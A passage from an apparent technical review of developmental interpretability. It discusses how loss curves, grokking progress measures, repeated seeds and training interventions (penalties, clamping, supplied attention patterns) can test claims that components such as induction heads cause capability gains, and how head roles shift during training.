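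Loss is continuous, but it measures confidence as well as correctness, as *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) points out. A model that already prefers the right token can cut its loss from 0.69 to 0.01 nats by raising that token's probability from 0.5 to 0.99. It could do this by scaling up all its logits, without forming any new component.

Behaviour can also change sharply without a sharp change in any one component. Barez and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues (2024), in which many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually and their combined effect produced the abrupt transition. A researcher looking for a head that changed as suddenly as the loss did might have ruled out every head responsible.

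### Drops that the total loss hides

Averaging the loss over many tokens can hide a real coincidence between a component's formation and a drop in loss on a particular skill. Suppose a network learns ten skills one after another, and each lowers the total loss by 0.1 nats over 100 steps. The total loss falls in a straight line for 1,000 steps, so the formation of the component behind the fourth skill doesn't seem to coincide with any change in the slope.

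Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such drops by extending Lan and colleagues' Loss Change Allocation method. They allocated the change in loss separately for each example, and to directions in weight space along which the loss curves sharply instead of to individual weights. They then grouped examples whose allocated loss fell at similar times.

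One test of the method used a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position but not by whether the sum required a carry. The share of digits that involved a carry was at most 51% in any of these groups, but reached 97% with the new method. About 36% of the new groups also had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups such as the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

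A smooth total loss is weak evidence against a developmental claim, because the component might have caused a drop in loss on a class of tokens too small to show in the total. But if training contains dozens of these hidden drops, a component that forms at almost any time will coincide with one, so the researcher should predict which tokens will improve before looking at the curves. The induction transition is less open to this objection, because its bump is visible in the total loss and the improved tokens are mostly the repetitions that a copying head would predict.

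The method doesn't identify a component by itself, since one direction can involve weights throughout the network. Its dates also depend on convention. Kangaslahti and colleagues place a breakthrough where the slope changes most between one short window and the next. On a falling loss curve, the slope decreases most where the drop begins and increases most where it levels off, so whether one looks for a decrease or an increase can move the date by the length of the drop.

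### Progress measures in grokking

The best-documented case of a component forming before behaviour improves is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but gets new data right only after much more training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network soon got all of these pairs right, but took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to get the others right.

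They worked out how the finished network does the task. It represents $a$ and $b$ as sines and cosines at five frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and combines them into waves that depend on the sum. The logit it gives to each possible answer $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. For other values of $c$, the waves are out of step and partly cancel.

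From this the researchers built two progress measures that track the mechanism inside the network. Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the five frequencies in the logits, and it falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task. Excluded loss is the training loss when they remove those frequencies, and it rises as the network relies more on the circuit and less on memorised answers.

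| Phase | Epochs | Progress measures | Ordinary losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high | training loss falls, test loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall | both flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling | test loss drops suddenly |

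The circuit thus forms over some 8,000 epochs during which neither the training loss nor the test loss reveals it. Nanda and colleagues attribute the final drop in test loss to a cleanup, in which weight decay shrinks the memorised solution once the circuit can replace it. This drop can be sudden. Suppose that on a new pair the circuit adds 4 to the right answer's logit, while leftover memorisation adds 5 to a wrong one, so the network gets the pair wrong. Once weight decay has reduced the 5 to below 4, the network gets it right, although the circuit hasn't changed. The drop depends on both the circuit and the cleanup, but someone who looked only for changes during the drop would find the cleanup without seeing that the circuit had formed earlier.

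However, when Nanda and colleagues gave the network enough training data, the training and test losses fell together, so the delay is not a fixed property of the task.

The measures are also retrospective. Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies because the finished network uses them, then looked for them at earlier checkpoints. A sixth frequency was prominent in the finished network's input embeddings, but the later parts of the network did not use it significantly. Structure that grows during training does not always become part of the mechanism, so a researcher who did not know the outcome could have followed the wrong frequency. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures cannot predict when grokking will happen, and Barez and colleagues make a similar point about nearly all the evidence for early warning signs.

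Later researchers have strengthened the evidence that internal changes come before performance improves. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) objects that the earlier measures showed the weights becoming more like the final solution but didn't show that the network was already computing anything meaningful. Its experiments detected an algorithm's intermediate variables in the network's activations well before the loss dropped. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that require no knowledge of the task but have a less direct interpretation. In *ILDR* (2026), a measure of how well the network's representations separate the classes rose before grokking in every run, on average 950 steps earlier.

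It is harder to tell which of these signals matter. Several could precede grokking because they reflect the same process, and some may precede it only on certain tasks. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) compares two signals on three tasks. One preceded grokking on all three. The other preceded it on modular arithmetic and bracket matching but not on SCAN, where the model turns commands into sequences of actions, so it cannot be a necessary step towards grokking in general. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) notes that the correlation between its signal and grokking time does not establish causation. To test for causation, the researchers intervened in training. The intervention delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average but did not prevent it in any of ten runs.

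Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that quantitative results from grokking carry over to language models, which train on far more data with few repetitions. But the same order of events does occur in language models. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found that circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge was on a plateau, before it improved rapidly. In BERT, syntactic attention also formed before scores on a grammar test improved.

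### What repeated seeds add

Researchers can repeat a training run with different random seeds, which change the initial weights, the order of the data or both. According to Barez and colleagues, van der Wal and colleagues (2025) found that capabilities generally emerge at similar stages across seeds, although some runs differ substantially. If the component's formation and the drop coincide across repeated runs, chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence is stronger if the timing varies between runs and the drop comes late whenever the component forms late.

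A correlation across seeds between when a component forms and when the loss drops is observational evidence, because the researcher randomises the seed and not the component. Suppose that each network learns to compose its layers at some point between steps 1,000 and 2,000, depending on the seed. Induction heads form 100 steps later, just as other mechanisms that need composition lower the loss. The timing of the heads and the timing of the drop would be perfectly correlated across seeds, yet a network prevented from forming induction heads would have the same drop. Varying the seed would isolate the effect of the heads only if the seed influenced the loss solely through them, but a seed for the initial weights affects every part of the network.

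König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, describe the same problem in comparisons of existing models that developers trained differently. A researcher who interprets a difference in outcomes as a causal effect has to assume that the groups of models would have had the same average outcomes under the same treatment. The researcher cannot test this assumption with observational data alone and needs either an experiment or prior knowledge of how the differences arose.

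Averages over seeds can also be misleading. Biderman and colleagues report that, near the point where a behaviour emerges, runs can fall into distinct clusters that generalise differently and use different internal mechanisms. If a component forms at step 1,000 in half the runs and at step 3,000 in the rest, the average is step 2,000, even though the component doesn't form at that step in any run.

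A single exception can be more informative than agreement across runs. If the loss drops in one run without the component, the component is not always necessary for the drop. The researcher must first check that the component is absent and not just below the detection threshold.

### Causal evidence or a list of candidates

Barez and colleagues write that the timing of induction heads' formation helps provide causal evidence that a single checkpoint cannot, but elsewhere in the survey they call the components that change during a transition candidates for the mechanism. The second, more cautious description fits timing alone better, because their evidence for causation comes from the altered architecture, which goes beyond observing when the heads formed.

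Timing can still rule out candidates that an ablation would not. For example, the Pythia head that suppresses the repeated name formed too late to explain the earlier fall in loss.

The list of remaining candidates may be long, because a component that formed before the drop could have made it possible, as the circuit does in grokking. Suppose that 40 of a model's 144 heads formed before a drop, 10 during it and 94 afterwards. Timing rules out the 94 as causes of the drop and leaves the other 50, along with any changes in the MLP layers. Narrowing the list to the 10 that formed during the drop requires the further assumption that a component affects the loss as soon as it forms.

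## Testing a developmental claim by changing the training run

Timing can narrow down which components might have caused a loss drop. To test whether a particular component did, a researcher can use a training intervention, which changes the training run so that the component never forms, or so that it works from the start, while the rest of the network learns as usual. Milder interventions only weaken the component or make it form sooner.

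Preventing the component from forming is the direct test of a developmental claim, because training with and without $C$ produces the two losses that the developmental dependence $D_C(t)$ compares. It also gives a substitute as much time to form as the original component had, which no ablation does.

Changing the training run lets the researcher control whether a component forms, so its formation no longer depends on any common cause. If learning to compose layers produces both the induction heads and the loss drop, blocking only the heads will leave the drop in place. If the drop instead depends on the heads, blocking them will shrink, delay or remove it.

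If the loss falls sooner when $C$ is supplied from the start of training, then the lack of $C$, or of something that does the same job, was delaying the fall. The loss might still have fallen eventually without $C$. In the two-parameter model, for example, supplying $u_1$ makes the loss fall sooner, although $u_2$ can learn the task alone.

Researchers cannot directly control whether a component forms, so they change the architecture, the loss function or the activations during training. They might also exclude from the loss the tokens that a copying head could predict. Each method can affect other parts of the network.

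### Making induction heads easier to form

Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture in their 2022 study. Normally an earlier layer has to supply the previous token that an induction head's keys need. In the "smeared key" architecture, each head $h$ can mix the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

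$\alpha^h$ is a number the head learns, and the function $\sigma$ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. In a text with A B and later A again, a weight near 0 makes the key at B's position almost equal to the key for A. The query from the second A then matches this key, and the head attends to B without a previous-token head. A weight of 0.5 would not work as well, because the keys at A and B would each contain half of A's key, and the head would divide its attention between them.

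The researchers made predictions from two hypotheses. If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, the abrupt improvement should now occur in one-layer models, and perhaps earlier in deeper ones. If the heads are one of several major sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. One-layer models with smeared keys developed more in-context learning than ordinary one-layer models ever do. In models with two or more layers, the transition came earlier than usual.

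This result counts against composition as the common cause, because a one-layer model has no second layer to compose with. Comparing the two one-layer architectures is also close to comparing models with and without induction heads, since the architectures differ only in the mixing step and its one extra parameter per head.

However, smearing lets any head use a pair of adjacent tokens to decide where to attend, so other mechanisms that need the previous token might also form sooner. The deeper models show that the improvement comes earlier when induction heads are easier to build, but nobody prevented the heads from forming in those models, so we don't know what would have replaced them. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but cautioned that larger models may have other mechanisms.

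### Penalising and rewarding syntactic attention

A researcher can also leave the architecture alone and add a term to the loss that penalises a structure. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with the attention heads in BERT that follow grammatical relations. They measured syntactic attention as the share of words for which the best head for a relation picks out the right partner, such as the verb for its object. In normal training, this score jumps at the start of a steep loss drop between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. It then levels off while the loss keeps falling, and accuracy on a grammar test improves later in the drop.

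This study found no significant correlation between syntactic attention and performance across 25 finished BERT models. Saphra, a co-author, cited that result in her parable about leftover heads. Someone who saw only that result might conclude that the heads are a by-product of training.

To test this, Chen and colleagues trained new models with the loss

$$L(x) = L_{\mathrm{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

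The first term is BERT's usual loss on hidden words. $D(x_i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ takes the highest attention weight that any head in any layer places between the two words, added up over both directions. A positive $\lambda$ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative one rewards it. The grammar test asks which of two similar sentences is acceptable, so guessing gives 50%. These are averages over three seeds:

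| Syntactic attention | Loss, step 100,000 | Grammar, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | Grammar, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppression throughout training raised the loss by 0.25 at step 100,000 and by 0.21 at step 300,000. These increases estimate the developmental dependence at those points. The suppressed models also showed no clear jump in grammar. The paper calls syntactic attention necessary for grammatical capabilities, which is a little too strong, because 62% is still well above chance. The paper also says that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of these capabilities.

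Models may need only a certain amount of syntactic attention, which would explain why suppressing it does damage even though natural variation between models makes no difference. Chen and colleagues suggest such a threshold because grammar started to improve in the promoted runs before syntactic attention had levelled off. If all 25 finished models were above the threshold, the differences between them would not matter, but a model far below it would still do worse.

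The promoted runs fit this explanation, since their grammar was about as good as normal. Their loss was lower than normal early in training but ended much higher. The reward favors syntactic attention whether or not the model uses the information, so it may keep heads from doing something more useful. The higher loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that syntactic attention harms a model that develops it naturally.

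When the researchers instead removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, syntactic attention formed sooner and more strongly than in normal training, and the loss at step 100,000 was 0.02 lower. The difference was statistically significant, but they had tried several durations and picked this one because it had the lowest loss at that step. By step 300,000, the two kinds of model had the same loss to two decimal places, and no difference in quality was significant. Briefly suppressing syntactic attention therefore sped up training without a lasting gain in quality.

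Longer suppression did more harm. If it lasted too long, the jump in syntactic attention never came, even after the penalty was gone. Models turned out worst when the researchers removed the penalty at around step 6,000, when the suppressed networks were going through a sudden improvement of their own. The effect of an intervention can therefore depend on when it ends, and a researcher who tried only one duration could have reported either a benefit or serious damage, depending on the duration chosen.

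### Suppressing heads in models that predict the next token

The same kind of penalty works on induction heads. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used it to study how well language models predict the time people take to read each word. They measured how much a model's surprisal, $-\log p$ for each word, improves a prediction of reading time based on word length and frequency. The improvement peaks around the time specialised heads form and then usually shrinks, even as the model's loss falls.

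They first tried ablation, removing one head at a time from five models at five checkpoints each to see whether the fit worsened most without the most syntactic or most inductive heads. None of the 200 correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In Pythia-70M at 2 billion tokens, removing stronger induction heads improved the fit more on one collection of reading data, with a correlation of 0.70, but the two-layer GPT-2 models mostly showed the opposite relation.

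Aoyama and Wilcox then trained two-layer GPT-2 models on 10 billion tokens with a penalty on either syntactic attention or copying. To penalise copying, they needed text in which they knew exactly where an induction head would attend. So at each training step they gave the model sequences of random tokens that repeat after 50 to 512 tokens, and penalised attention from each token to the one that followed its previous occurrence. The highest prefix-matching score of any head stayed close to zero throughout training, and in-context learning improved less than in the normal run.

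This is the prevention experiment that the 2022 study lacked, and it supports the claim that in-context learning in small models depends on the formation of induction heads. But the test for the heads used the same kind of random sequences as the penalty. The network might have learned to stop copying random tokens while still copying in ordinary text, so the experiment could understate the effect of preventing the heads. It could also overstate that effect, because the penalty might have weakened other uses of the context. At about 64 million tokens, when the heads would normally have formed, the suppressed models temporarily predicted late tokens worse than early ones. Aoyama and Wilcox suspect that copying began to emerge and briefly raised the penalty, so the intervention may have disturbed the training.

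Models with suppressed syntactic attention generally ended up fitting reading times better than the normal model. Suppressing copying improved the fit on some reading datasets and worsened it on others, and the fit of many altered models still declined after the peak. The paper notes that its penalties might not have suppressed the whole transition, because other behaviours that appear at that time, such as memorisation, could have survived.

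Induction heads are not necessary for the decline in fit to human reading. An unaltered one-layer model can't form them, yet its fit still peaked and then declined. A model with no attention layers had no decline. Induction heads could still make the decline worse in deeper models.

### Removing heads at the end or from the start

Penalties act on all heads at once, and the network can partly offset them. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a method it calls clamping, which fixes chosen activations at every training step while gradients flow to the rest of the network. The idea comes from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control selected cells.

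They trained two-layer attention-only transformers with eight heads per layer. Every training sequence contains two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The network has to give that character's label. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the network can't memorise which label belongs to which character and has to read the answer from the context.

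The network first learns to divide its guess between the two labels it has seen, which gives a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, and an accuracy of about 50%. After a plateau, the loss drops abruptly to nearly zero and accuracy reaches 99.99%. At the same time, second-layer heads learn to attend to the right label. All eight behave like induction heads to some degree, Head 3 most strongly.

Singh and colleagues then removed second-layer heads in two ways:

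| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove one head from the finished network | Almost no change, except for a fall of about 1% in accuracy without Head 3 |
| Remove every head except Head 3 from the finished network | About 98% accuracy |
| Train from scratch with only one head, for each of the eight in turn | Near-perfect accuracy every time, but the abrupt drop comes later |

Without Head 3, the other seven heads together can solve nearly all the sequences, so they do carry out the computation, though the first row alone might suggest that they do nothing. The last row shows that training doesn't need any particular head. All these runs began from the same random weights, so differences in initialisation can't explain the delay.

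The developmental dependence on the seven missing heads is therefore large during the delay and close to zero at the end of training, which means that those heads affect how fast the network learns. When the researchers trained Head 3 with just one other head, the loss curve was already close to the full network's, so most of the gain in speed came from having a second head.

But these experiments test only claims about individual heads. Head 5 wasn't necessary for the drop in this network, but having some induction head might have been. The experiments don't test that, because every altered network could still form one.

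How fast each head learned when trained alone also failed to predict the order in which the heads formed in the full network. Head 3 learned fastest alone and formed first in the full network, but Head 1, which formed second, was the third slowest alone. Singh and colleagues suspect that Head 1's development depends on what Head 3 has already learned, but their further tests gave mixed results.

### Supplying parts of the induction circuit

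The same study used clamping to find out why the loss drops abruptly. The researchers divided the induction circuit into smaller computations and supplied different ones from the start of training. They did this for the circuit that uses Head 3, since a network with that head alone still has an abrupt drop. Their results point to three subcircuits:

- **Previous-token subcircuit:** a first-layer head attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
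- **Matching subcircuit:** the second-layer head matches its query with the right key.
- **Copying subcircuit:** the second-layer head carries the label to the output.

| Supplied from the start | Loss curve while the rest is learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Long plateau, then an abrupt drop |
| Only the attention pattern of a previous-token head | Much the same |
| Previous-token subcircuit | Abrupt drop, lasting less than 40% as long |
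| Copying subcircuit | Short plateau, then a drop about a quarter as long |
| Previous-token and copying subcircuits | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| Previous-token and matching subcircuits | Smooth exponential fall |

The drop is abrupt when at least two of the subcircuits have to develop together, and roughly smooth when only one is left to learn. Earlier accounts focused on the previous-token and matching subcircuits and often treated copying as easy.

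Singh and colleagues explain this with a model in which three learned vectors are multiplied together. Three single numbers are enough to see why it works. Let the output be $abc$, the target 1 and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

If all three numbers start at 0.01, this rate is about 0.0001, because changing $a$ has little effect on the output until $b$ and $c$ have grown. The output takes about 99 units of time to reach half its target, and most of that growth happens in the last few units. If $c$ is 1 from the start, the output reaches half its target after 4.6 units. If $b$ and $c$ are both 1, it takes 0.7 units, and the error shrinks exponentially from the beginning.

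For comparison, the researchers took checkpoints from normal training, gave each one a perfect matching pattern, and measured the loss. This loss reflects how well copying works at each checkpoint, and it also changed abruptly. When matching was available throughout training, copying developed smoothly and quickly. The checkpoint tests correctly dated the improvement in copying, but only the training intervention showed that copying had been delayed until another part of the circuit developed.

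Another experiment supports the division into subcircuits. Increasing the number of image classes slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes generally delayed the drop in the full network. If the clamps had only made the whole task easier, we would not expect the two subcircuits to respond differently.

The main results on subcircuits held for five different initialisations. But the network is small, little besides induction can solve its task, and the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output faded during training. The results explain how an induction circuit can produce an abrupt drop, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the drop in a language model comes from one.

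### Supplying the right attention pattern

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, supplied only the information about where to attend. In one of their tasks, a one-layer transformer reads 16 random bits and then predicts 16 more. Each new bit depends on three earlier bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The three positions stay the same throughout a training run, so the network can learn them.

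In normal training, the loss alternates between long flat periods and sharp drops. In the example the paper examines, a drop occurred when two heads together learned which positions determine one output bit. The researchers intervened by writing the correct positions as a matrix $A$ of zeros and ones and adding $c \cdot A$ to every head's attention scores before the softmax, an idea from Gopalani and Hu (2025). The network then learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

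The other task uses rows of coloured cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, according to one of 256 possible rules, which the network has to infer from the earlier rows. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells no network made progress in 10,000 steps. With attention biased towards the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, whatever the length of the row.

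This is good evidence that the delay in these networks came from having to find the pattern. The result is less surprising for the task with random bits, because $A$ contains exactly what the network has to discover about the data. But the network still had to learn to combine the three bits, and the experiment shows that this is easy once the right positions are known.

The result doesn't show that the capability requires attention heads. Baherwani and colleagues also trained an MLP-Mixer, which combines positions through a fixed learned matrix instead of attention. It learned the random-bit task about ten times faster than the transformer, although it did worse on the coloured cells. The task requires a route from the right inputs to each output, and a component other than attention can provide it.

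The paper cautions that its synthetic tasks use attention patterns based on position, and that patterns based on content, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently. Singh and colleagues partly filled this gap in their clamping study. When they gave Head 3 the attention pattern of a perfect induction head, learning became smooth there too.

Baherwani and colleagues also studied Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, but without changing their training. They took the first checkpoint that completed a given prompt correctly and inserted some of its attention patterns into the previous checkpoint. Patterns from 16 heads were enough to recover most of the improvement. They had chosen those heads because each had a large effect on the same prompt, so some recovery was to be expected. Like the transplants of the suppressing head in Pythia, this experiment doesn't show what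 training would have produced without those patterns.

### When an intervention changes more than its target

A training intervention is evidence about a component only if its effect comes through that component. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty might also affect some related factor, but argue that it at least targets something strongly associated with syntactic attention, because they aimed it specifically at syntactic relations. They also suppressed syntactic attention for different lengths of time, which moved its onset, and grammar consistently improved after the new onset. This makes it harder to attribute the results to general damage from the penalty, since such damage would not be expected to follow the onset.

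However, the penalty probably affects attention to nearby words in general. Grammatically related words are often close together, and the suppressed models did put less of their attention on nearby words. Some of the damage to grammar could therefore come from losing local information of any kind. A useful control would be an equally strong penalty on pairs of words that are just as far apart but not grammatically related. If that penalty did not damage grammar, the syntactic explanation would be much stronger. The paper does not report such a test.

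Supplying a component can also have side effects, even if the component works perfectly. Singh and colleagues first tried fixing the first layer's weights to those of a fully trained network. The second layer learned much faster if those weights came from a network with the same initialisation as its own. The other first layers worked just as well, but their outputs lay in directions that the new second layer was initially less able to use. If the researchers had tested only the matching first layer, they would have overestimated how much a working first layer speeds up learning.

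They therefore clamped activations instead of weights and compared several versions of the clamp. Forcing a previous-token pattern on one or a few first-layer heads made little difference, but forcing it on all eight slowed learning severely, probably because other first-layer heads normally help the copying subcircuit and the clamp prevented this. A researcher who tried only the eight-head clamp might have concluded that previous-token attention hinders learning.

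Some of the clamps also make the task easier than a naturally formed component would. When Singh and colleagues supplied the previous-token subcircuit, they gave the second layer clean inputs, whereas a real first layer adds several signals together in the residual stream. Part of the speed-up therefore comes from the cleaner signal. They point out that the loss still dropped abruptly even so, which strengthens their case that the remaining parts interact.

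### Substitutes in the altered run

If the loss drops as usual in a run without the component, the network may have formed a substitute that develops only when the component is missing. To find out, the researcher has to examine the altered network's internal workings as well as its performance.

When syntactic attention was suppressed in the BERT experiment, the loss began to fall quickly at about step 6,000, earlier than in normal training, and for a while the suppressed model did better than the normal one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an alternative strategy that relies more on distant context. As evidence, they found that the model's predictions improved first when it could see a long stretch of text, and only later when it could see a shorter one. The strategy only partly substitutes for syntactic attention, since it lowered the loss but left the model with worse grammar.

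In the clamping study, Singh and colleagues forced one second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label and left the other heads free. The network still learned the task, and the loss fell smoothly, but the substitute solution was stranger. The network copied both labels from the context and then used the clamped head to subtract the wrong one. The researchers hadn't seen this solution arise naturally when there were more than two possible labels, so a survey of normally trained networks would not have revealed it.

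The substitute can also come from components that the researcher left alone. When the clamped head divided its attention equally between the two labels, it carried no information about which was right. The network did not use that head and formed induction heads elsewhere in the layer, with the usual abrupt drop in loss. To test whether a network needs induction at all, a researcher would have to block every head that could learn it and then check that none had learned it.

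### Necessary, sufficient or only faster

A component can be necessary for a capability without being sufficient. With $a$, $b$ and $c$ above, fixing any one of them at zero keeps the output at zero, but supplying one does not produce the output until the other two have grown. So if supplying a component brings no immediate improvement, that is not evidence against its necessity. For example, supplying the previous-token pattern alone barely changed the loss curve, but the pattern could still be necessary.

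The reverse error is to infer that a component is necessary from an experiment that only supplied it. If supplying attention patterns or smeared keys makes a drop happen earlier, this shows that the component can be enough to produce the drop, given everything else the network has or can quickly learn. Showing that the drop depends on the component requires runs that prevent the component from forming, such as those with penalties on syntactic attention or copying.

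The length of the runs also matters. If Singh and colleagues had stopped their single-head runs when the full network finished learning, they might have reported that the task requires several heads. With 512 coloured cells, the ordinary transformers made no progress in 10,000 steps, but they might have learned the task with more training. In that case, supplying the pattern would only have sped up learning.

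## Components whose role changes during training

In most of the experiments above, a component kept its function once it had formed. Other components stop performing their function, are replaced in it by another component, or start performing a new one. Ablating such a component soon after it forms can produce a different result from ablating it at the end of training.

### Ablation as a curve over training

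Repeating an ablation at checkpoints throughout training produces a curve of the ablation effect $A_C(t)$. Each point comes from an intervention, so it is causal evidence about the network at that step. The curve as a whole is only observational evidence about learning, because nobody changed the training run. Singh and colleagues note in their clamping study that the quantity such a curve tracks may or may not have influenced how the rest of the network learned.

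The two-parameter model with decay shows how much the curve can move while the capability stays the same. After the initial drop, $u_1$ slowly shrinks and $u_2$ takes over:

| Time | Value of $u_1$ | Ablation effect of $u_1$ | Ablation effect of $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 47 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 117 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 600 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The loss is below 0.0001 in every row. Halfway through the handover, each parameter looks fairly unimportant on its own, although removing both would raise the loss by 0.5. A researcher who tested only that checkpoint might conclude that the capability lay elsewhere.

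The effect of ablating a component can also change during training when the component itself does not. The effect falls if another head learns the same job, and rises if later layers come to depend on the component's output. It can also fall because the rest of the residual stream grows. Transformers rescale the stream before each layer, so an output vector of fixed length then makes up a smaller part of the layer's input.

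The curve changes sign if the component starts to impair the capability. Suppose that head X alone raises the right answer's logit by 4. Later in training, head Y raises it by 5 and X lowers it by 1. The total is 4 both times, but ablating X lowers the logit by 4 at first and raises it by 1 later. Roughly the reverse happened in Pythia, where the heads that copied the repeated name were harmful early in training and slightly useful later.

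### Induction heads that drop out

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed induction heads through the training of three language models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through 8 of 64 alternative MLPs, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

Xu tested eight to ten checkpoints of each model on 2,000 sequences of random tokens. Each sequence contained a pair A B and ended with a second A. For every head, Xu compared the attention from the second A to B with a baseline for the other positions, and counted the head as an induction head if the ratio was at least 50. Xu screened all the heads at each checkpoint. Tracing only the final induction heads backwards would have missed any that had stopped being induction heads by the final checkpoint.

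In all three models, the first heads passed the screen within about 20 billion tokens, in training runs of 300 billion to 5 trillion tokens. But the heads that passed at that point were mostly not the ones that passed at the end. Xu measured the overlap by dividing the number of heads in both groups by the number in either, and got 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100.

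An overlap of one third can result from heads joining the group or from heads dropping out. If one head passes at first and two more join it later, the overlap is one third even though no head has dropped out. This is roughly what happened in OLMo, which gained heads and lost none. In the other two models, strong heads declined. OLMoE's two best induction heads at formation had ratios of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end. Each group has only about three to six heads, so a single head changes the overlap considerably.

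The screen measures where heads attend, not whether the model needs them. Xu therefore set groups of heads to zero and measured the change in how often the model's top prediction after the second A was B:

| Heads removed | At formation | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, three heads that later dropped out | −10.2 points | +0.3 |
| Pythia, final induction heads | not reported | −3.8 |
| OLMoE, heads that later dropped out | −10.3 | −4.0 |
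| OLMoE, heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 |

By the end of training, the three Pythia heads had become attention sinks, putting most of their attention on the first token whatever the text. Removing them at that point had no measurable effect. They had done much of the copying when the model first learned induction, but someone who had only the finished model would have had no reason to connect them with induction.

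In OLMoE, the heads that dropped out still mattered as a group. Xu explains this by the roles they took on later. One became a sink, and removing it alone at the end of training caused a loss of 0.3 points, within the range of the controls. The two strongest became duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second A to the first. Removing one of these alone caused a loss of 3.1 points, although it no longer passed the screen for induction. Removing a head that had always been a duplicate-token head, and had never looked like an induction head, caused a similar loss of 3.2 points.

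Xu infers that finding the earlier A is a step in the induction circuit, so these heads changed roles within the circuit instead of leaving it. This is plausible, but in the standard circuit no head attends from one A to the other, because a previous-token head provides the information needed to find B. A duplicate-token head could pass on the position of the first A, which a later head could use to attend to the token after it. Path patching from the duplicate-token heads to the remaining induction heads would test this, but Xu does not report it.

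### How far the ablations can be trusted

For each result at the end of training, Xu compared the damage from removing the chosen heads with the damage from removing random heads in the same layers, using four to eight random draws. With so few draws, removing the chosen heads would still do the most damage one time in five (four draws) or one time in nine (eight draws) even if they were no different from the random ones. The strongest results are more convincing than this because the differences are large. Removing the permanent duplicate-token head did 3.2 points of damage, while random removals did about 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

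A more serious problem is that the finished models get only about 4–5% of the test sequences right. A model with 5% accuracy cannot lose 10.2 points, so the figures at formation and at the end cannot be compared directly. Ablating the final Pythia heads lowers accuracy by only 3.8 points, but that is most of what the model had left. This loss also shows that the test could still detect damage, which makes it more believable that ablating the three dropped heads caused none.

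The low final accuracy also raises doubts about how stable the capability was. Xu concludes that the function persists while the heads that perform it change. But accuracy at formation must have been at least 10%, because removing heads lowered it by that much. By the end of training, the models had therefore lost about half or more of their accuracy on this test. They may still have copied well in ordinary text, where repeated phrases are longer and more predictable, but the ablations don't test this because Xu scored them only on random tokens.

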